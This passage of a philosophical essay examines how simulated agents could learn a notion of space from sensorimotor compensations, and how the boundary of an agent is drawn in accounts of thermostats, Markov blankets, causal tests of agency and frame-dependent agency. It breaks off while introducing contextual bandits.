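### An agent that starts without a notion of space

Terekhov and O'Regan (2013), in *Space as an invention of biological organisms*, turned Poincaré's idea into a procedure that a simulated agent can follow. In the simplest version, the agent is a tray in which a muscle slides a single light sensor from side to side beneath scattered lights. A second sensor registers the state of the muscle. The agent has no information about where the light sensor is, or even that it has a location.

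1. The agent sweeps the sensor across the tray and records the light reading that goes with each muscle reading. While everything else stays still, this record predicts all it will sense, and it has no use for a notion of space.
2. All the lights shift by the same amount, and the record stops working. The agent makes another sweep and a new record.
3. For each old muscle reading, it looks for the new muscle reading that gives the same light as before. The pairs make up a function, which Terekhov and O'Regan call φ. The change is "compensable", because φ gives the muscle state that restores each earlier reading.
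4. The agent repeats this for many shifts and many arrangements of lights.

Each shift of the lights has only one φ, which is the same for every arrangement of lights. Suppose the muscle reading is x² when the sensor is at position x, and the lights move 0.2 to the right. The sensor then has to move 0.2 to the right to get the same light as before.

| Position of the sensor (unknown to the agent) | Muscle reading before the shift | Muscle reading that restores the same light |
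|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

With completely different lights, a shift of 0.2 would produce the same pairs. If π is the rule that turns positions into muscle readings and d is the size of the shift, then

φ(p) = π(π⁻¹(p) + d),

and the lights appear nowhere in the formula. The agent knows neither π nor d, but it can collect the pairs, and it can chain them. Applying φ twice takes 0.01 to 0.09 and then to 0.25, which is where a single shift of 0.4 would have taken it. The functions therefore behave as displacements do: they don't depend on what is displaced, and two of them in a row make a third.

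The agent that Terekhov and O'Regan simulated moves in two dimensions. It has nine light sensors on a sliding patch and eight other sensors that give a distorted reading of the patch's position. Terekhov and O'Regan let the agent scan 200 randomly placed lights, moved it by one of 8,281 jumps that it did not control, and let it scan again. It then passed three kinds of test. It recognised that a circle of lights and a square, triangle or star had undergone the same displacement. It could tell whether a circle had been stretched during a jump, even when the stretched circle looked more like the original view than an unstretched one did. It also recognised that routes with two, three or four legs led to the same place as a direct jump, though less reliably as the number of legs grew.

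Terekhov and O'Regan conclude that the agent invents the notion of space without assuming that space exists. They are right in that nobody told the agent how many dimensions there were, or how its muscle readings were related to positions. But they did supply the sweeping, the rule for matching readings, the instruction to store the matches as functions, and the methods for comparing and chaining those functions. They also kept the lights still during each sweep, and scattered them densely enough that different positions gave different readings. The simulation shows that a suitable procedure can extract a notion of space from readings and commands, but not why an agent left to itself would come up with that procedure.

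Terekhov and O'Regan say that an agent can acquire space in this way only if it can act and its environment sometimes changes in ways its actions can compensate for. Compensating means using an action to restore a sensory reading, so being able to act amounts to having a return link. (Their 2016 version is titled *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*.)

### From displacements to a map

An agent can know that two displacements are the same without knowing how far apart two places are. In *Learning abstract perceptual notions* (2019), Terekhov and O'Regan used the functions to measure distance. If the same φ links two pairs of muscle readings, the readings in each pair count as equally far apart. In the table, the step from 0.01 to 0.09 is as long as the step from 0.25 to 0.49, though the muscle reading changes three times as much in the second. They tried this on a one-dimensional agent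 with two light cells, five lights and 191 random displacements, and the corrected muscle readings closely matched the true positions. They describe the algorithm as designed ad hoc.

Laflaquière and colleagues did something similar with a simulated robot arm that lies flat, has four joints, and carries a light sensor at its tip. Many combinations of joint angles put the tip in the same position facing the same way, and the agent groups these as one "point of view". An object made of ten lights then moves from place to place without turning, and after each move the agent looks for a posture that restores its earlier view. It found such a posture 648 times. In most of the other cases, the tip would have had to go beyond the arm's reach.

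These 648 points of view formed a map with the right topology, in which neighbouring places in the world were also neighbours on the map. But the agent had measured distance by differences in joint angles, so the map was bent into a tube, and equal movements of the tip had unequal lengths on it. To correct this, the agent compensated for each movement of the object from many starting postures. All the compensations for one movement correspond to the same displacement, so they should be equally long. The program set them to their average length, refitted the map, and repeated this ten times. In two dimensions, the tube became a flat sheet. When the agent planned shortest routes, its tip followed a curve with the first map and nearly straight lines with the corrected one.

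This demonstration takes a large shortcut. The program found the compensating posture from the geometry of the arm and the true displacement of the object, without using the light sensor. Laflaquière and colleagues acknowledge that a naive agent would have neither, and call the method illustrative. Their work is evidence that compensations contain enough information for a map. Terekhov and O'Regan's simpler agents are better evidence that an agent could find compensations for itself, because they matched light readings.

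What goes on the map depends on both what the agent can do and what changes around it. The arm could turn its sensor, but the object never turned, so the agent treated turning as a change of state. Terekhov and O'Regan's two-dimensional agent couldn't rotate its patch, and would not have counted orientation as spatial either. If an agent can adjust the sensitivity of its sensor, however, it can cancel a general brightening of the light, and by Poincaré's criterion brightness then becomes an extra dimension of its space. Laflaquière and colleagues accept this result. The extra dimension is useful to an agent that can compensate for changes in brightness just as it does for displacements, though it looks like a mistake from outside.

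### One number in a gradient

Barandiaran and colleagues count a swimming bacterium as an agent, even though it seems to have no notion of space. An observer sees *E. coli* swim through water towards food, but on their account, for the bacterium there is only a single intensity that rises and falls in correlation with the turning of the filaments that propel it. They conclude that it has no access to its own displacements, and that being in a spatial gradient is irrelevant from its point of view.

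The bacterium does have a return link, because swimming changes the concentration it senses. If somebody moves the source of sugar farther away, the bacterium can undo the change by swimming until the concentration is what it was before. But it can do the same if somebody dilutes the sugar, which is not a displacement. Because it senses only one number, it can't tell whether it has compensated for a displacement or a dilution. Terekhov and O'Regan's agents avoid this problem because they have richer readings and store a sweep of them.

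Some animals fall in between. Barandiaran and colleagues mention a proposal that honey bees find their way home by bringing a series of remembered views back into sight in the right order. A bee that did only this would have a sequence of places, but no distances between them.

### Music, genes and faces

An agent's space doesn't have to be physical, even on Terekhov and O'Regan's account. They describe an agent that never moves and senses only sound. It is a single hair cell that vibrates most strongly at its natural frequency, which it can change by adjusting its stiffness. When a chord shifts up a fifth, the agent can restore its old readings by tuning itself up a fifth. The function for this retuning is the same for every note and chord. For such an agent, pitch would play the role that position plays for us, and a piece of music would be rather like a silent film in which objects appear,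 move and vanish.

Terekhov and O'Regan call this a false notion of space because it corresponds to nothing in the room. It still has the properties that made their other agents' functions count as displacements. A step of a fifth is the same wherever it starts and whatever it transposes, and two steps in a row combine into another step.

Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, make the much broader claim that living things at every scale navigate spaces, and that intelligence is skill in doing so. Molecular networks move through a space of possible patterns of gene activity. Cells move through a space of physiological states, such as different concentrations of ions. Groups of cells move through "morphospace", the space of possible body shapes.

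Fields and Levin's main example for gene activity is the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow lost parts. Barium blocks the channels that carry potassium across cell membranes, and a planarian's head quickly degenerates in a barium solution. The rest of the worm then grows a new head that barium doesn't harm. Only a handful of genes differ in activity between this head and a normal one. Planarians don't encounter barium in the wild, so they presumably haven't evolved a specific response to it. Fields and Levin add that the cells don't divide fast enough to try out random changes and keep the successful ones. They say nobody knows how the cells find the few useful changes among an astronomical number of possible ones.

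They raise the possibility that the cells recognise barium's effect as a case of a more general problem, such as a change in the voltage across the membrane, for which they already have a solution. If this is right, the feat is easier to understand, but "navigation" seems a less apt word for it, because the cells would be reusing a solution rather than searching the space of possible ones.

Whether the word "space" adds anything here depends on how strictly it is defined. Fields and Levin define a space as "just a collection of states, together with some notion of similarity" or distance between them. By this definition the bacterium has a space too, and they say that such microbes operate mainly in the space of chemical concentrations. This doesn't really conflict with Barandiaran and colleagues' account of the bacterium, because concentrations can be more or less alike whether or not the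 bacterium has any notion of where it is.

The definition is easy to satisfy. In *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants*, Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2015) note that one can describe all of an agent's postures, or all the outputs of its camera's pixels, as a mathematical space, but neither is what we usually mean by "space". They look instead for a structure that stays the same when the environment changes.

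Fields and Levin's best evidence for something more than a list of states comes from anatomy. When experimenters scramble a tadpole's face, the eyes and jaws move along unusual paths, sometimes overshoot and come back, and eventually form a largely normal frog face. A salamander's leg regrows from wherever it was cut and stops growing when it is complete. In these cases a system reaches the same end from different starting points, and its distance from that end seems to affect what it does next, so "navigating" is a reasonable description. But a thermostat also brings a room to 20 degrees from above or below. The tadpole can correct more things, in more ways, but this doesn't require its tissue to have a notion of the space it is moving through.

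A stricter test would be whether the same step has the same effect anywhere in these spaces, as a musical interval is the same from any starting note. Raising one gene's activity by a fixed amount can have quite different effects depending on which other genes are active, so there is no obvious reason to expect such uniformity. Fields and Levin say that organisms should split their enormous range of possible states into manageable spaces, and that such spaces tend to have simple symmetries. Their clearest examples are the movements of objects and the behaviour of physical fields. For gene activity, their example is an organism that compensated for one disturbance. A single compensation is homeostasis, whereas a space in Poincaré's sense would require a whole family of compensations that combine in a regular way.

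### A loop through two spaces

The planarian is also a good test of what "the same space" could mean once we allow spaces that aren't physical. Fields and Levin write that it looks for moves in the space of gene activity that let it keep its normal physiological state. On this description, it acts in one space in order to control its position in another:

barium → disturbed ions → changed gene activity → different proteins → restored ions

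The cells presumably sense some consequence of the disturbed ions and respond by changing which genes are active. If gene activity and physiology are two spaces, the planarian doesn't perceive and act in the same one. The change in gene activity still corrects the physiological disturbance that prompted it, which closes the feedback loop. Requiring agents to perceive and act in the same space is a poor criterion, because the planarian would fail it in an episode where feedback saves its life.

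One could instead put all the variables into a single large space. Fields and Levin do this by treating the separate spaces as parts of an organism's overall "action space", which covers every way it can change itself or its surroundings. The planarian then perceives and acts in one space, but so does anything else whose inputs and outputs we choose to list together, including the shielded street lamp. The number of spaces therefore depends on how an observer has sorted the variables. To find out whether the planarian's actions affect what it senses, one has to trace the causal arrows from those actions to its inputs.

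Fields and Levin also argue that a system uses its resources most efficiently if perception and action rely on the same internal data structures. This would be a reason to expect reading 3, a common code, in organisms under pressure to save resources. It doesn't show that the planarian has such a code, and a less efficient organism could still be an agent.

### Does "the same" add a requirement?

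If Terekhov and O'Regan are right about how an agent comes to have a space, that space consists of changes that the agent and its surroundings can both produce. The agent therefore both perceives and acts in any space it builds this way, and doesn't have to join two separate spaces. If the requirement that an agent perceive and act in the same space refers to the agent's own space, the word "same" is then redundant, because a return link is enough to make the space shared.

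The acting involved may be very slight. The simulated agents only move or retune their own sensors, without affecting any light, and that is enough to give them a return link. A security camera on a motorised mount could build a space by panning back and forth, although it can't change anything it sees. Anyone who thinks an agent must alter what it perceives is asking for more than a shared space.

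The best objection is that a bacterium has a return link but no space, so a return link can't be enough to give an agent a shared space. This seems correct, so the claim has to be conditional: if an agent builds a space out of its own compensations, that space is shared. A critic could go on to require that every agent have such a space. That would be a separate requirement after all, and it would exclude bacteria and thermostats, but because they have no space at all, not because they perceive in one space and act in another. The critic would also need to explain why an organism that finds its food without a map isn't acting.

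A second objection is that an agent might have a space it didn't build. Terekhov and O'Regan grant that an agent which knew in advance that space exists might be able to reconstruct it without acting. Suppose the engineer copies the first robot's map into a third robot, which has no moving parts and whose camera is bolted to a wall. It could perhaps use the map to work out where things are from the images it receives, and print their positions on a screen it can't see. It would then have a space in which it perceives but doesn't act, because the map was built from another robot's movements.

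## Who decides where an agent begins and ends

The robot whose camera is bolted to a wall perceives in a space where it never acts, but only if we count it as a separate agent from the robot that built its map. If we count the two robots as one system, that system moved around, sensed the effects of its movements and built its own map. The two descriptions differ only in where they draw the boundary between agent and environment. We have to draw that boundary before we can apply any definition that mentions perceiving and acting.

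### One thermostat, two boundaries

Suppose we draw the boundary of a thermostat around the controller alone (its sensor, memory and switch). Its action is then the signal to the boiler. The boiler warms the room, which changes the next reading, so the controller has a return link from its action to its sensor.

Now suppose we draw the boundary around the controller, the boiler and the heated room together. This larger system's input is the outdoor temperature, and its output is the heat that leaks through its walls. If the boiler works harder, more heat leaks out, but the effect on the outdoor temperature is negligible, so the larger system has practically no return link from its output to its input.

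| | Controller alone | Controller, boiler and room |
|---|---|---|
| **Observation** | Room temperature | Outdoor temperature |
| **Action** | Signal to the boiler | Heat lost to the street |
| **Does the action affect later observations?** | Yes | Hardly at all |

The path from the signal to the sensor exists with either boundary. The wider boundary encloses the whole path, so using that path no longer counts as acting on an environment and sensing the result.

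Moving the boundary inwards can instead create a return link. A shielded street lamp that keeps a record of its own signals has no return link if its memory chip counts as part of the lamp. If we draw the boundary around the processor and treat the chip as environment, writing to the chip is an action and reading it is an observation, so the processor has a return link. People do something similar when they write in a notebook and read it later. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of the mind of a forgetful man who relies on it. If they are right, looking something up in it is more like remembering than perceiving.

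### Predicting with goals

Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat something as an agent when doing so helps us predict what it will do. This is the intentional stance, in which we assume that the thing has beliefs and goals and will act rationally on them. In the physical stance, we instead predict its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because describing its mechanism ("start heating if it is too cold") is about as simple as describing its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature"). A game-playing computer is much easier to describe by its goal. For example, the policy network in the Go program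 AlphaGo reacts to each board position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a probability. They describe a "device" by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal, assuming that it usually takes the best action for that goal. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives the two kinds of description equal probability. If M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and M_d its probability averaged over the possible mechanisms, then

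P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

For example, if the behaviour had a probability of 1 in 1,000 given the goals and 1 in 9,000 given the mechanisms, the probability that the system is an agent would be 0.9.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle chose each move from what was in front of it and its own last move, which allows for more than 10¹⁴ different rules. As an agent, it had one of four goals, one for each balloon. Their results correspond to these odds:

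| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The slow route to the blue balloon still counted strongly in favour of agency, because the balloon was hard to reach. In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then went to a different one. It was classed as an agent only if the observer allowed for changes of goal; otherwise, the device description fitted better. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions in this way, and call the probability subjective.

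Their method doesn't require a return link. A goal is a score for the history of a system's inputs and outputs, so a shielded street lamp could have the goal of being on whenever its sensor reads dark. Goals about things a system never observes are harder to represent this way. The woman who makes a will wants her children to be provided for after her death, and the score could express this only through what she observes and does while she is alive.

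The method doesn't find boundaries either. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, so somebody has already decided whether the system is the controller or the whole house. One could run the calculation for both and choose the boundary that gives the better prediction, but each boundary has different outputs to predict, and it isn't obvious how to compare the two predictions.

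### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe, so it isn't an agent by this test. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that the method of Orseau and colleagues, which is based only on what a system actually does, might count the rock as an agent.

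In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can step left or right. The squares are icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p and slides to the other side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and if it steps left, its chance is

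p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

The first expression minus the second is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so stepping right is better when p and q are both above one half or both below it.

| p | q | Chance of cheese, stepping right | Chance of cheese, stepping left | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

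If the mouse usually slides the opposite way from its step and the cheese is probably on the right, the mouse should step left. An experimenter can change these two probabilities, make the mouse aware of the change, and see whether its policy changes to match.

Two further experiments show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter makes the mouse's final position independent of its step, the mouse should stop responding to where the cheese is, because its step can no longer help it get the cheese. If the experimenter instead makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

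The mouse can pass this test without sensing the result of its step. In the example, the step affects the mouse's position, which affects whether it gets the cheese, but nothing leads back to the decision. The mouse does have to become aware of changes to p and q. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it could learn about them over repeated trials, in which case it has a return link from one trial to the next, as Dretske's bird did while it was learning. But they also note that a human can learn about such a change from someone else. If a lawyer tells the woman making a will that a new law requires a second witness, she will find one, and so she passes the test without sensing anything that the will brings about.

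An ordinary thermostat has a return link but fails the test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they count the training of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy once it stops changing. In both cases they widen the boundary to include the system's past. They consider this an insight because they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

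The procedure also groups decisions into agents. In one common design, a learning program has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that guides the choice by predicting the reward for each one. The procedure finds two agents in a model of this program that includes the critic's predictions, but only one in a coarser model. When a person works with a robot that shares her goal, the procedure assigns all of their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake, and hope to find a way to distinguish agents that have the same goal.

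### Looking for the boundary in the statistics

Another approach is to look for a boundary in how variables depend on one another. In a network of variables, a Markov blanket is a set that separates one part from the rest. Once you know the values in the blanket, knowing the variables on one side doesn't help you predict those on the other. Karl Friston, who developed the free energy principle, uses Markov blankets to mark the boundary between living things and their environments. His blankets consist of sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards.

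The thermostat's reading and its signal form a blanket around its memory, because the room affects the memory only through the reading, and the memory affects the room only through the signal. If the doors and windows are shut, the walls form another blanket, this time around the room. Somebody who knows how warm the walls have been over the past day would learn nothing more about the room from a weather report. The definition of a blanket gives no reason to prefer either boundary. Even a stone has a blanket, since its surface shields its core. A system can also have a blanket without a return link, because its active states may have no effect on its sensory ones, as in the shielded street lamp.

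Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that researchers have confused two kinds of Markov blanket, which they call Pearl blankets and Friston blankets. A Pearl blanket, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a model that helps scientists make inferences. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. They compare this to confusing a map with the territory. The mathematics supports Pearl blankets, but researchers have used blankets to settle where minds and living systems end, and even to argue that the Earth's climate regulates itself. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that such conclusions need extra metaphysical premises and depend mostly on them.

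Commentaries disagree about how to respond. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, think the sharp distinction overlooks a range of views between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. *There is no "inference within a model"* is more critical of blankets and argues that neither kind is suitable for settling the philosophical debate between internalism and externalism, which is roughly about whether the mind stops at the edge of the body. Intermediate views may well exist, but they wouldn't help us choose between the two blankets in the house.

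A blanket around a fixed set of variables is also poorly suited to describing things that move. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. The glider can't be identified with a fixed set of cells, because it occupies different cells as it moves. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) defines action and perception for patterns of this kind.

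This is difficult because everything that happens on the grid follows its rule, which may involve chance, so a pattern can't make anything happen beyond what the rule produces. Biehl and Polani therefore say that a pattern acts at a given moment if some other pattern could have occupied the same cells in exactly the same surroundings and been different a moment later. In that case, no one could have predicted what the pattern would do from its surroundings alone. To define perception, they take all the patterns that share the same past and group together the surroundings that give those patterns the same chances of developing in each possible way. A pattern's perception is the group that its actual surroundings belong to.

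If an agent has a memory M and an environment E, it performs actions at time t exactly when

H(M_{t+1} | E_t) > 0,

which means that someone who knew the present state of the environment would still be uncertain about the agent's next state. Suppose that the thermostat consists only of its memory of whether the boiler is on, and that its environment is only the room temperature. At 18 degrees the memory will next be "on" whatever it was before, so there is no uncertainty and the thermostat doesn't act. At 20 degrees, in the gap between its two thresholds, it stays on if it was on and off if it was off. It is therefore acting when it leaves the boiler alone, but not when it turns the boiler on in a cold room.

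This strange result also depends on how much we include in the environment. If we add the radiators, their warmth shows that the boiler is on, and there is no longer an action at 20 degrees. Biehl and Polani's definition of an action sets no condition on what the pattern perceives afterwards. It also doesn't determine which patterns count as entities, so somebody has to choose them by a separate criterion. Biehl and Polani leave goals to future work.

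### Four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that there is no single fact about whether a system is an agent. They start from the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, but split its requirement of a norm into having a goal and adapting to pursue it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal.
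2. Where its boundary lies depends on a choice.
3. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on a choice of causal variables.
4. Whether it has a goal depends on a choice of what makes a goal meaningful.
5. Whether it adapts depends on a choice of which changes in behaviour count.
6. Therefore whether it has agency depends on these choices, which together make up a reference frame.

The second premise has the most support. Abel and colleagues mention the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we could count either as part of her or as part of her surroundings. They also cite work by Nan Jiang on programs that use a neural network to process observations. We can draw the boundary around the whole network or around its last few layers, and the choice can change properties such as which policy is best.

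For the third premise, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' example of a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, somebody builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is its goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. The labels therefore depend on which variables the model includes. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the models don't contradict one another, because each describes relationships among different variables.

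The fourth premise rests on how easy it is to invent goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Formally, any behaviour is optimal for a system that gets the same score whatever it does. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore need some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals. This shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal, but something else still might. The experiments with the mouse are an attempt to find goals by intervening instead of only watching.

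The fifth premise is ambiguous, because a thermostat adapts in the sense that its signal depends on the temperature, but not in the sense that its rule changes. This ambiguity is perhaps less troubling, since people who distinguish the two senses don't have to disagree about the thermostat. Plasticity, the influence of observations on later actions, captures the weaker sense, and measuring changes in the policy could capture the stronger one.

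Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and say they have neither a formal proof nor an exact definition of a frame. Their conclusion needs more care, because four properties could each depend on a frame while their combination didn't. For example, every frame that gives a rock a goal might also rule out its adapting, so the rock would be an agent in no frame. To show that a system's agency depends on the frame, one has to find a frame in which the system has all four properties and another in which it lacks at least one. This is easy for a thermostat but much harder for a person crossing a road, because in any sensible frame she is pursuing a goal and adapting to the traffic.

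### Is agency arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call the choice of a reference point "arbitrary". This could mean that the system doesn't settle the choice, or that no choice is better than any other. Their examples support at most the first, weaker claim. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest that we could compare frames by how well they help us predict or explain a system, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance.

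Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 is moving at 105 relative to the ground. This doesn't make speed a matter of taste, because choosing a frame fixes the speed, and we can calculate it for another frame.

Whether the thermostat has a return link also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Two people can agree on every step in the causal chain from the signal through the room to the sensor and still disagree about whether the link exists. Once they agree on a boundary, they can work out whether the action leaves the system and comes back. An engineer repairing the controller needs the narrow boundary because she has to know how the controller reacts to the room. A gas company predicting how much fuel the house will use in cold weather can treat the whole house as one system.

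Anyone who chooses a frame also has to keep to it. Suppose someone counts the room as part of the thermostat, so that the whole system keeps itself at 20 degrees, and then counts the room as environment, so that the system senses the effects of its actions. She has described two systems and shown only that each meets one of the conditions. Similarly, if the payroll program's boundary includes the employees who complain about their pay, their complaints can't also count as feedback from outside.

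The comparison with speed is limited because physicists know which frames are allowed and how to convert between them, but nobody has worked out such rules for goals and adaptation. Under a permissive enough frame, a rock rolling down a hill could count as an agent because it has the goal of reaching the bottom and adapts to bumps. This frame seems wrong because it would exclude almost nothing, which was also the problem with Russell and Norvig's phrase "can be viewed as".

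### Systems that draw their own boundary

Those who define agents by self-maintenance reject the second premise, at least for living things. Their reason, as McGann (2014) explains in *Situated Agency*, is that a living cell distinguishes itself from its surroundings, whether or not anyone observes it. It does so because its processes depend on one another in a closed network, so nobody can interact with one of them without affecting the rest.

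This reply deals fairly well with Bohr's stick. The processes in the person's body depend on one another and repair her hand, but they don't maintain the stick. She can include the stick when describing what she can reach, but using it doesn't make it part of the network that keeps her alive. The theory also offers an answer to the fourth premise, because a system that has to keep itself going has a goal that doesn't depend on who describes it.

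However, a closed network can have more than one boundary. Cummins's family of cats was one example, and McGann discusses another, in which people interacting become caught up in a shared activity that gains its own momentum. Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo hold that the interaction can then be autonomous in the same sense as a cell, while each participant remains autonomous too. De Jaegher and Tom Froese still don't call the interaction an agent, because we don't normally think of social interactions as having a perspective. McGann concludes that agency belongs to situations and not simply to the individuals in them. So even people who think that living systems produce their own boundaries disagree about how far those boundaries determine what counts as an agent.

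Larissa Albantakis and her colleagues hope to find such boundaries by analysing causes, which might also work for artificial systems. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) studied small simulated creatures that move left or right to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Each has a brain of up to eight nodes that are either on or off: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes between them. The researchers let the creatures evolve for 30,000 generations, traced the causes of their movements back up to 15 steps, and measured how much came from the sensors and how much from the hidden nodes.

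Successful creatures with only one sensor relied more on their hidden nodes than creatures that did the same task with two, presumably because they had to remember more. Creatures with two sensors and a harder task also had longer chains of causes, but a similar share of these causes came from the hidden nodes. The degree to which an action comes from within therefore depends partly on what the creature has to do.

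"Within" still refers to a boundary that the researchers chose, as Juel and colleagues acknowledge that they used "agent" for a set of nodes picked in advance. They suggest a stricter definition, from earlier work by Albantakis, which requires an agent to have "stable, self-defined and self-maintained causal borders" and actions that originate inside it. To find the borders, they propose looking for highly integrated groups of nodes, where the whole group has causal effects that its separate parts don't account for. They didn't apply this method to the creatures.

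If some systems have boundaries of their own, their return link doesn't depend on an observer. A swimming bacterium changes the concentration of sugar outside its membrane, and the sugar then affects it from outside, wherever a biologist draws the line. A thermostat doesn't produce or maintain a boundary, so whether it has a return link would still depend on whether the observer counts the room as part of the thermostat.

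## Systems that sense one thing and act on another

Even with its boundary fixed, a system can sense one thing and act on something quite different. The cases below range from a device whose thermometer has nothing to do with its heater to a language model that runs commands and reads the results. In each case, the boundary goes around the controller, person or program that turns observations into actions.

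### A thermometer in Oslo and a heater in Lima

Suppose a controller reads a thermometer in Oslo and turns on a heater in Lima whenever the reading is high. Heating a room in Lima has no effect on Oslo, so the controller has no return link. A relevance link is harder to rule out. Lima is south of the equator, so warm weather in Oslo usually means winter in Lima, and the rule would tend to heat the room at the right time of year. To remove this link, suppose the thermometer is in a laboratory where the staff toss a coin each morning to set the temperature to 15 or 20 degrees. The reading then has no bearing on whether heating will make the room in Lima comfortable.

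Now suppose somebody gives the controller the goal of keeping the room in Lima at the same temperature as the laboratory. The room is at 15 degrees with the heater off and at 20 with it on. These are the chances that the two temperatures match:

| | Reading of 15 | Reading of 20 | Reading unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heater off** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Heater on** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The reading can raise the controller's chance of choosing the right setting from 50% to 100%, so the relevance link is as strong as it could be. The controller can keep its old rule, on when the reading is high and off when it is low, because that rule already matches the temperatures. Only the outcome we use to judge the controller has changed.

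If the relevance link distinguished agents from other things, a device could become an agent because its owner thought of a purpose for it. Franklin and Graesser might accept this, since they let a designer supply an agent's agenda, but their definition still excludes this controller because it has no return link. It uses feedforward control, so it would never detect an open window in Lima.

On the causal test, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, so it matters how the controller received its goal. Suppose two controllers behave identically until somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. One has a hard-wired rule and will fail the test as the thermostat did, by turning the cooler on when the room should be warm. The other is a program that works out the right setting from a description of the equipment, and it will pass because it will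 change its rule as soon as somebody updates the description.

### A pilot on another continent

A pilot in a ground station flies an uncrewed aircraft thousands of kilometres away, so she fails reading 2 if "place" means where her body is. Her return link is intact, because the horizon on her screen tilts when she banks the aircraft. If the signals travel by satellite, the picture may lag behind her commands by a second or more. She then has to make small corrections and wait, for the same reason that a thermostat with a delay has to correct gradually.

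The connection can also fail in only one direction. If the pictures stop but her commands still get through, she is like Anscombe's writer with closed eyes. She can finish a turn intentionally, but her errors will accumulate. If the pictures continue but her commands stop getting through, she still perceives the place where she is trying to act, but she can't affect it and has lost the return link through the aircraft.

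We could also ask whether the aircraft is an agent. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have proposed that something has mental states only if no one else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, illustrates this condition with a marionette. An aircraft under the pilot's direct control fails the condition. If it loses contact and an autopilot flies it home, nobody's beliefs about each particular movement explain that movement, so the condition no longer rules out mental states, though this doesn't show that the autopilot has beliefs.

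Only the self-maintenance definition leaves it unclear whether the pilot is an agent. She is alive, but Barandiaran and colleagues assess particular interactions, and a crash wouldn't injure her. To count her as an agent, they would have to say that flying well serves some other norm of hers, such as remaining a competent pilot.

### A program that chooses headlines

A news site has several headlines for the same story, and a program decides which one each visitor sees. It knows something about the visitor, such as the time of day and whether she is using a phone. After she has clicked or left, another visitor arrives, and the choice of headline has no influence on who that is. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. If x is what the program knows about a visitor, a is its choice of headline and r is the reward (1 for a click, 0 otherwise),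 then

p(r | x, a) depends on a,

but p(next x | x, a) = p(next x).

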